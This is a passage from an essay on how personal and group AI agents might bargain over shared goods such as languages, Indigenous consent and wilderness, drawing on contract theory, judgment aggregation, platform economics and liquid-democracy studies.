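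Group liability has its clearest advantage when outsiders can tell which community broke a promise but not which member. For example, sabotage might come from inside A's territory, where A's members can investigate and B's can't. If outsiders have a 1 percent chance of tracing the culprit, a personal deposit would have to be 100 times the gain from cheating to deter it. If A's members can catch 80 percent of culprits, they need a penalty of only 1.25 times the gain. But if they also catch only 1 percent, a member who could gain 5 by cheating would face an expected loss of only 0.1 from a penalty of 10. Charging the community would then compensate the victims at innocent people's expense and deter almost nobody.

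## Are there goods that personal agents cannot bargain over?

A community can keep a promise for longer than any of its members live. Some things people value also last only as long as a community sustains them, such as a language, which needs speakers, or self-government, which needs citizens who take part. A personal agent can't obtain such goods for one person alone, which might seem a strong reason to have group agents.

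### Clean air and living languages

People can enjoy some goods only if others enjoy them too. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls these participatory goods. A language is one, because its last speaker has nobody to talk to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives friendship and team games as further examples. People produce these goods by the same activity through which they enjoy them. Clean air is not a participatory good, even though nobody can clean only their own share of a town's air, because each person breathes separately and clean air would be just as good for the town's last inhabitant.

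Réaume thinks this affects who can have a right to them. A factory that pollutes the air may violate each resident's own right to breathe safely, but one speaker could hardly require a whole community to keep a language alive for her sake. Goemans reports in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy* that Réaume considers one person's interest too weak to justify a right to the core of such a good. She concludes that only the group can hold that right. The group holds it against outsiders, who must not interfere and may owe the group some support, but can't use it to force its own members to speak the language.

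Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, calls such goods communal. He gives the example of a convivial party, which people can enjoy only as a shared experience. His article *Can communal goods be human rights?* opens by discussing a "new generation" of human rights, which people invoke to make claims about the environment, peace and economic development.

The philosopher Charles Taylor makes a broader claim in his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods". He opposes the view that all value belongs to individuals, and that a society's good is therefore just the sum of its members' goods. Rothfork explains Taylor's reasoning in the teaching notes *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers*. An experience is satisfying in its particular way only because of an understanding people have developed together. A pun, for example, is funny only to people who share a language.

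Taylor argues that if the experiences a culture produces are worth having, the culture is worth fostering for itself, not just as a tool for producing them. Something other than a sea wall could keep houses dry, but nothing except music could give people what they get from making it, and years of practice also change what they are able to value. He says something similar about citizenship, in which people take part in their own rule. A personal agent couldn't give its user the experience of making laws with her neighbours, even if it got her excellent ones.

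Individualists can accept most of this and still deny that a culture matters apart from the people who enjoy it. In Joseph Raz's account, people hold a group right jointly because their combined interests are strong enough to impose a duty on someone, although no single member's interest would be. Jan Narveson is more sceptical of group rights and insists that only individuals literally have values or make decisions. James Morauta points out that one person could logically have a right to make others speak his language with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that most people would reject such a right because it would give him power over his equals. But that is a moral objection, so the social nature of the good isn't enough to prove that only groups can have rights to it.

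The individualist reply largely works for bargaining. A personal agent can easily record that a language is worth 10 to its user if at least 600 people speak it and nothing otherwise. Some philosophers believe that a group has value beyond anything it does for its members. Personal agents would leave that value out, but so would a group agent with a mandate to add up its members' gains.

### Buying a language for less than it is worth

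Even if personal agents value a language correctly, a buyer may be able to get their users to act against each other's interests. Suppose a language has 1,000 speakers who each gain 10 from it, and it dies if fewer than 600 remain. A media company would save 5,000 if it no longer had to serve them in that language, so it offers 1 to each speaker who gives up the language. Each speaker's outcome depends on how many others accept.

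| Others who accept | Speaker refuses | Speaker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 or fewer | 10 | 1 |
| 401 or more | 0 | 1 |

If everyone expects the others to refuse, they all refuse and the language survives. But anyone who expects 401 others to accept does best to accept too. If all 1,000 expect this, they all accept, and the company pays 1,000 to destroy something worth 10,000. Each personal agent has done the best it could for its user, given what it expected.

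Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, developed a general theory of such deals. One party, the principal, makes offers to many others, and each acceptance may help or harm people who refuse. If the offers are public and each deal is separate, the most the principal can earn is

W − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ),

where W is the total value to everyone, including the principal, and each r is what a person would get by refusing while the others went ahead as planned. If nobody gives up the language, W is 10,000 and each r is 10, so the company earns nothing. If everyone gives it up, W falls to 5,000, but each r falls to zero because a lone refuser has nobody to talk to. The company can then keep nearly all of the 5,000. It gains from making refusal worthless, even though half of the total value disappears.

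Segal shows that when acceptances hurt those who refuse, deals of this kind generally lead to too much trade, or at best to the right amount. His examples include "yellow dog" contracts, in which workers promise not to join a union. A monopolist can similarly pay customers not to buy from rivals. If enough of them sign, no rival enters the market, and customers who refused also pay the monopoly price.

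His main results assume that people settle on the expectations that suit the principal. Agents that can talk to each other might avoid this, since each speaker has good reason to refuse once they believe enough others will. But the company can respond by treating people differently. It could offer 11 each to 401 speakers, who would accept regardless of what the others did. That costs 4,411, less than the 5,000 it saves, and the other 599 speakers lose their language without receiving anything.

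Economists call this strategy divide and conquer. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, studies a principal who can't count on people to expect the outcome she wants. In a large class of cases, her best scheme ranks people and wins them over in order. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, considers a principal who must offer everyone the same contracts. In the language example, the company would have to offer all 1,000 speakers more than 10 each to be sure of success, which would cost the company more than the language is worth to the speakers. But an equal offer of 1 could still succeed if each speaker expected the others to accept.

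Secrecy can also prevent divide-and-conquer offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that these offers can arise when everyone sees them, but not when each person sees only their own offer and assumes, even after a surprising one, that the others received the expected terms. The speakers still wouldn't be safe under secrecy, because they might all expect the language to die and accept 1.

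The company might not even have to pay anyone 11. Segal cites his work with Michael Whinston, which found that a monopolist who approaches customers one at a time may be certain to shut out rivals at no cost. The same reasoning applies to the language. If so many speakers refused that the company needed all of the last 401, it could pay them just over 10 each and still profit. The first speaker it approaches therefore knows that refusing won't save the language, and accepts an offer of almost nothing. So does each speaker after that, until 401 have accepted.

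### Promising to refuse if enough others do

A group agent for all the speakers would compare the company's 1,000 with the 10,000 its members would lose, and refuse. Personal agents could get the same result with a conditional contract, in which each speaker promises to refuse the company's offers, but only if at least 600 speakers sign. A speaker risks nothing by signing, because if too few people sign, she is free to take the money, and if enough sign and keep their promises, she gets 10 from the language instead of 1 from the company.

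The contract also needs a penalty, because the company could offer signers 11 to break it. Suppose all 1,000 speakers sign, and anyone who sells must pay 15, shared among those who stayed, if the language dies. To win over 401 speakers, the company would have to pay each of them more than 25, or over 10,025 in total. The penalties would give the other 599 speakers about 10.04 each, slightly more than they lost. If only 600 people signed and the other 400 sold, a single signer could end the language by selling, so the penalty would have to be far higher.

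Free riding is less of a problem here than it was with the archive of all life on Earth. People could enjoy the archive without paying for it, but a speaker who takes the company's money loses the language. Participatory goods may therefore be easier for personal agents to protect than clean air. That advantage disappears if people can damage a practice and still enjoy it. If parents could accept a payment of 1 to send their children to a school that uses another language, and still use their own language with their friends, each would gain 1 by accepting while the others refused.

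Conditional contracts can also help the buyer. The company could offer a contract that says if all 1,000 speakers sign, they keep the language and each pays the company almost 10. If anyone refuses, all the others give up the language in exchange for a generous payment. A speaker who expects everyone else to sign must choose between paying almost 10 and losing the language. The language survives, but the company takes nearly all of its value, almost twice what the company would save if the language ended. Segal proves that a principal (here, the company) who can make any conditional offer does best with a scheme like this, which combines an efficient outcome with the harshest possible threat.

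He doubts that it would work in a large group, because some people won't answer. If each speaker has a 1 percent chance of missing the message, all 1,000 will answer with probability

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004.

The company would then almost certainly have to carry out its threat or abandon the plan. The speakers' contract is much less likely to fail, since about 990 of them would receive it and only 600 have to sign.

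So personal agents can protect a language if they can make binding promises before the company starts making offers. A community that already has a group agent doesn't depend on that timing. But a group agent with a mandate to maximise its members' total gain would also sell the language if someone offered 12,000. Members who think no price is high enough would have to put that in the mandate.

### Who can say yes for a people?

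Some decisions may belong to a group even if every member has an excellent agent. Under Article 32 of the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states must consult an Indigenous people through its "own representative institutions" before approving a project that affects its lands, with the aim of obtaining its free and informed consent. A study for the UN Human Rights Council derives this principle from the right to self-determination and treats the right to say yes or no as one that people have as nations or peoples.

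Suppose a people has 1,000 members, and a mining company collects signatures from the personal agents of 900 of them, but the people's own council refuses consent. The signatures are good evidence of what the members want, and might lead them to replace the council, but they aren't the consent that Article 32 describes. A group agent wouldn't automatically have the authority to consent either. If the government or the mining company had appointed it, it wouldn't be the people's own institution, however accurately it predicted their wishes.

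A person can accept this without believing that a people has interests beyond those of its members. On Raz's view, the members could jointly hold the right to decide, so none of them would have a separate share of it to sell. Personal agents lack the standing to consent in this case, even with exact information about what the land is worth to each member.

This standing doesn't extend easily to every value community. If rights exist to protect choices, a group must be able to choose before it can have rights, and *Group rights and shared interests* notes that it is doubtful whether groups have that kind of agency. People who share only a love of wilderness have no council or procedure for making decisions. They could create both by appointing a group agent and agreeing on its mandate, but they would still lack an Indigenous people's historic claim to particular land.

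The Declaration isn't a treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 32 allows a state that has sought consent in good faith to go ahead after a refusal. An institution can also give consent that some of its members oppose, so those members need the same protections as dissenters in any bloc.

### When the votes do not add up to a position

An institution that speaks for a group has to turn its members' opinions into one answer, but majority voting can produce two different answers. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree that giving up the rise is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

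| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In this example of the discursive dilemma, all three workers are consistent and reject the sacrifice, but a majority accepts each of the reasons that together require it. A people considering a mine could face the same problem if its members agreed to accept only a project with repairable damage, fair royalties and a trustworthy operator. A group agent that polled them on each condition might then consent to a mine that every member opposed.

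List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that work for any consistent opinions the members hold, treat all members alike, and settle every question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. When the questions include two separate claims and whether both are true, no such rule can guarantee that the group's views are complete and consistent and that the group accepts what follows from them. Mongin (2018) describes this in *Judgment Aggregation* as the first of many impossibility theorems on the subject.

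A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these demands. It can vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows, or it can let one person decide when the votes conflict. The members' opinions may also happen to fit a pattern that avoids the problem. If an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent, so the group's views are consistent too. A value community may come closer to this pattern than a random crowd, but shared values don't guarantee it.

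The problem can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes may commit it to an answer that most members reject. A group agent that negotiates a long treaty one clause at a time could face the same problem, especially if outsiders hold it to its earlier agreements. Personal agents avoid this as long as their users make separate deals, but they face it too when they have to produce a joint position.

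A mandate should therefore specify in advance whether the agent will ask members for their reasons or their conclusion. In the workers' case, an agent free to choose after seeing the answers could justify either decision by pointing to a vote.

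## Would people still need groups if everyone had a cheap delegate?

To run a group, someone has to write the mandate, collect members' opinions and decide how to combine them when they conflict. If everyone had a good, cheap personal agent, people might skip this work and make a separate deal whenever they needed somebody's help.

Ronald Coase asked a similar question about companies in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). If markets coordinate people so well, why does so much work happen inside firms? He answered that using markets involves transaction costs, so a firm makes sense when organising the work internally costs less than buying it outside.

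Shahidi and colleagues expect cheap AI agents to change which activities firms do themselves and which they pay others to do. Agents make it cheaper both to make contracts and to run groups, so groups won't necessarily get smaller.

### Cheaper contracts and cheaper groups

Suppose a community can either make an outside contract with a person, at a cost of m, or admit that person as a member. Members become harder to manage as the group grows, so the nth member costs a × n. The group should keep growing until the two costs are equal, which gives a size of

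n = m/a.

| | Outside contract (m) | Internal cost (a) | Best group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Agents help mostly with contracts | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Agents help equally with both | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Agents help mostly with running groups | 10 | 0.05 | 200 |

Contracts become ten times cheaper in each of the last three rows, but the best group size may fall, stay the same or double. A group agent that can interview every member would greatly reduce internal costs, but it wouldn't make community A's 15 dissenters want wilderness. Cheap computing does little to reduce the costs of that kind of disagreement. Agents may therefore enlarge groups whose members mostly agree and break up groups whose members don't.

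The formula also covers only groups that exist to save on contracts. The ten owners who could each sell settlers a refuelling site, for example, would gain from setting a joint price even if separate contracts were free.

### Why people hire intermediaries

Personal and group agents are both intermediaries. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne reports three reasons Peyman Shahidi gives for why people use human intermediaries. An intermediary may cost less than doing the job yourself, know things you don't, or have made the same kind of deal many more times.

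Once everyone has an agent, low cost will be the weakest reason to use a group, because copying software costs almost nothing. Expertise will be a stronger reason, because any good agent will have general knowledge, such as how a lease works, but not a platform's private sales data or a community's knowledge of which members keep their promises.

Experience is harder to replace. Someone may buy a home once a decade, while a realtor handles sales all the time. Shahidi and colleagues think an AI agent could learn from millions of transactions and give every user "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor", but somebody has to pool the records. If a million households each buy a home once a decade, a company that runs all their agents would have data on 100,000 purchases a year, while a household that keeps its data to itself would have only its own purchase to learn from. The realtor's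 advantage would then pass to the company, unless households formed an association to pool the records themselves.

People also use intermediaries to hide who they are. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously. Anonymity can stop sellers from raising their prices. A personal agent could conceal its user's name, but a series of purchases might still reveal the plan. A single buyer is harder to pick out among the members of a group.

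### What happened when search became cheap

The internet offers a partial precedent. According to Shahidi and colleagues, many economists expected online search to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it mostly didn't. One possible reason is that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so searching still didn't seem worth the time. Agents would remove that obstacle. But prices can also vary because products differ, and agents that match people more closely to particular products might increase the variation. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare.

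Easier search also created new intermediaries. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, describe how the internet's rapid growth made it hard to filter offers, find suitable partners and know whom to trust. Platforms such as Amazon and Google took over much of this work, and by 2024 Google had close to 90 percent of the search market. Realtors, headhunters and financial advisers also still have clients.

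People sometimes bypass a platform. An Airbnb guest may arrange a second visit directly with the owner, and eBay blocks messages in which users try to share contact details. These cases suggest that people need an intermediary most when they are looking for a partner and deciding whether to trust them, and less once they know each other. But the cases don't show how many brokers the internet displaced, so they are weak evidence about how many brokers AI agents would displace.

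### The companies behind the agents

Even if personal agents replaced every human broker, each agent would need an AI model, computers to run it and access to the sites where deals happen. A few companies might control all three. If agent providers need to build their own foundation models (the large general models underneath most AI products), Shahidi and colleagues expect the agent market to be about as concentrated as the foundation model market.

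They also distinguish between a "bring-your-own" agent, which a user takes from site to site, and a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. A bowling-shoe agent is convenient and works well on its own platform, but it may steer people towards whatever earns the platform the most money. Platforms can also try to keep other agents out. In March 2026, LaMontagne reports, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon.

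Steering can be hard to notice because users rarely see which options their agent left out. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that small biases add up over a task with many steps, even if each step seems to help the user. If a biased choice costs the user 1 percent of the remaining value at each of 20 steps, the total loss is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent.

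A provider could also influence a bargain over values. If one company ran the agents of nine wilderness lovers in the running example and made them ask for settlement, 36 star systems would stay untouched instead of 45. Identity checks wouldn't reveal the problem, since each agent would still belong to a real person.

Agents that share a model can cause problems even if the provider is honest. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models made much more similar choices than people did when nothing rewarded them for agreeing or differing. They were far better than people at coordinating on the same choice, but far worse at making different choices when that was rewarded. This similarity could help speakers of a language all sign the same contract to protect it, but it could also lead a thousand agents to crowd a quiet beach by sending all their users there.

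### Agents that answer to their users

Kapoor and colleagues describe intermediaries by whether they represent one side or go between the sides, whose interests they serve, and how far they control what the sides can do. A lawyer should represent a client and serve that client's interests. A digital platform goes between buyers and sellers for its own profit and sets the rules under which they deal. A group agent is supposed to resemble the lawyer, but it becomes more like a platform if its members can't leave it or make deals without it.

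Kapoor and colleagues expect most successful early agents to be "platform agents", which serve the companies that control them. These companies already have users, data and billions of dollars invested in AI, and they can buy or obstruct smaller rivals. Many of their challengers want to become platforms too.

An agent that has learned about someone for years would also be hard to replace, because a new one would have to learn about them from scratch. But Krier expects switching to become almost effortless and thinks agents will have much weaker network effects than social media. He may be right if users can take their agent's memory with them. If they can't, a disloyal agent could keep its customers simply because of what it has learned about them.

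As an alternative, Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and run on the users' hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They want governments to fund capable open models and affordable computing, since a company that rents out its model could later change the terms. They also want common standards for communication between agents, and want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents or trapping users' data.

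These advocates would still need matchmakers to find partners, and clearinghouses to check transactions for fraud and collusion. Kapoor and colleagues don't think clearinghouses would become the new platforms, because each would do only one job. That may be too optimistic, because a clearinghouse that every advocate has to use could raise its fees or exclude people even if it only checked transactions.

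They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that the makers of advocates could also give in to the profit motive, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They reply that agents can themselves weaken network effects, for example by creating a group chat for people who use different messaging services. Their argument is about incentives, and the market might develop differently.

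### An economy that somebody has to design

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect an enormous economy of trading AI agents to emerge without a plan. They also expect it to be highly "permeable", meaning that events inside it strongly affect the human economy. Automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse. Agents that negotiate at similar speeds could spread a crisis before anyone had time to intervene.

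No single user can change how permeable this economy is. People would have to act together to set limits, so even a world of personal agents would need a government or some other collective institution to make its rules.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for shared resources. If two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation, for example, one can give way in exchange for some of the other's currency, then spend it on something its user cares about more. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division of resources passes his "envy test" if no one would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Better agents might still bid more cleverly, and people without agents would need some other protection.

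Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to represent groups. If every group's agent got its own budget of the same size, people could gain by splitting into smaller communities, as they could under a rule of one vote per community. Suppose each of the 100 people receives 10 units and each community's agent receives another 100. Community A then has 700 units, or about 11.7 per member, while the smaller Community B has 500, or 12.5 per member. A simple solution is to let group agents spend only what their members give them.

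### Four ways to combine personal and group agents

People don't have to choose one kind of agent for everything. The table compares four mixed designs.

| Design | Who decides | Who may leave | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club for one deal | Each member, by accepting the terms or not | Anyone, until they sign | Those who signed, for that deal |
| Personal agents instruct a group agent | The group agent, under its mandate | Any member, until a deadline | Everyone who is still a member at the deadline |
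| Transferable votes | Whoever holds the votes when voting closes | Anyone can take their vote back before then | Everyone the decision covers |
| Nested layers | The state, then the provider, then the user | Users can change provider, but not the law | Everyone obeys the law, and customers obey their provider's terms |

Krier calls the most temporary version of a club a "flash coalition". If a company wants to build a noisy depot, the agents of nearby residents find each other and draft common terms. Each agent then signs or declines for its user. The club makes the company an offer, divides the payment and dissolves. The residents need to agree only about the depot. Apart from members' temptation to exaggerate their needs, the main weakness is that the club doesn't last. If the company breaks its promise ten years later, the residents have to organise again, and the company can't hold a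 dissolved club to its promises.

A longer-lasting design keeps the group agent but gives every member a personal agent to instruct and check it. Each personal agent privately reports what its user wants and what they would never accept. The group agent combines these reports under its mandate, negotiates with outsiders and sends back a draft. The personal agents then explain the draft to their users, who can object or leave before a deadline. Few people would read a long treaty themselves, so this check could make the group agent much more accountable. But it is weak if all the agents share a model and its errors, a risk that *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also describes. The personal agents might then misread a harmful clause in the same way as the group agent.

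### When votes can move from person to person

In liquid democracy, people can vote directly or lend their vote to someone else, who can pass it on again. The original voter can take it back at any time. Krier imagines personal agents handling this delegation continuously, with a different trusted delegate for each subject.

Germany's Pirate Party tried liquid democracy with human delegates on the LiquidFeedback platform. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed almost 500,000 votes and 14,964 delegations made there between 2010 and 2013. Members could delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue. Most voters received no delegations, but 38 people received more than 100, and inequality grew over time. According to a *Der Spiegel* article quoted in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), one man's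 "vote was like a decree", although he held no party office.

These super-voters changed fewer decisions than their power would suggest. Kling and colleagues found that 84.9 percent of results would have been the same without delegations. On average, delegates reversed the outcome in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. Public voting and the risk of losing delegations may have restrained them, but Kling and colleagues warn that this restraint might not last.

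Members also didn't seem to choose delegates mainly for their views. Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their eventual delegates 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a random pair. A personal agent could compare voting records and find a closer match.

Votes have also become concentrated in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members usually vote with digital tokens. Hall and Miyazaki (2024), in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, found that voters who were more active received more delegations, which suggests that people chose with some care. Online hubs for finding delegates significantly increased both delegation and voting, but participation remained fairly low.

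Concentrating votes in a few delegates can worsen decisions even if the delegates are competent, because fewer independent judgements are left to offset each other's mistakes. In an example from *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), a majority vote is right with probability 0.997, but this falls to 0.731 if everyone delegates to the single best judge. Personal agents could create the same problem quickly if they all looked for the most reliable delegate.

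*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) proposes keeping delegations secret until voting ends, so that people can't follow the crowd. Each voter would also name backup delegates and a vote to use if all of them failed. In experiments based on real voting data, this reduced the share of votes lost from 26 percent to 3 percent when popular delegates failed. The system reveals delegations under pseudonyms after the vote, so a community might still punish dissenters if it could link them to their pseudonyms.

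The main weakness for bargaining is that people can take their votes back. Suppose A's agent holds 60 votes and negotiates for 60 untouched systems, but the 15 dissenters withdraw before it signs. A's agent would have only 45 votes left, so B would want to reopen the talks. B could insist that A freeze its delegations before negotiations begin, but then the dissenters would have to decide whether to stay before seeing the terms.

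### Layers inside layers

Krier compares his mixed design to a set of Russian dolls. The law is the outermost doll and forbids agents to help with crimes such as fraud. Inside it, each provider sets terms for its customers, and each user directs their agent within those limits. Krier adds that in large negotiations, higher-level agents could combine people's wishes by neighbourhood or city.

The weak point is the provider's layer. Suppose a user wants her agent to organise a boycott of its provider, which is legal but against the provider's terms. She would have to find another company. Krier thinks competition will give her alternatives, because more companies are developing models and many others can customise them. But if three companies served nearly everyone and all had the same rule, it would bind users almost as a law does, even though nobody had voted for it.

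A value community could avoid this by running agents for its members on an open model. But the community would then be the one providing the agents, so a dissenter who left might lose the agent that could have helped her do so.
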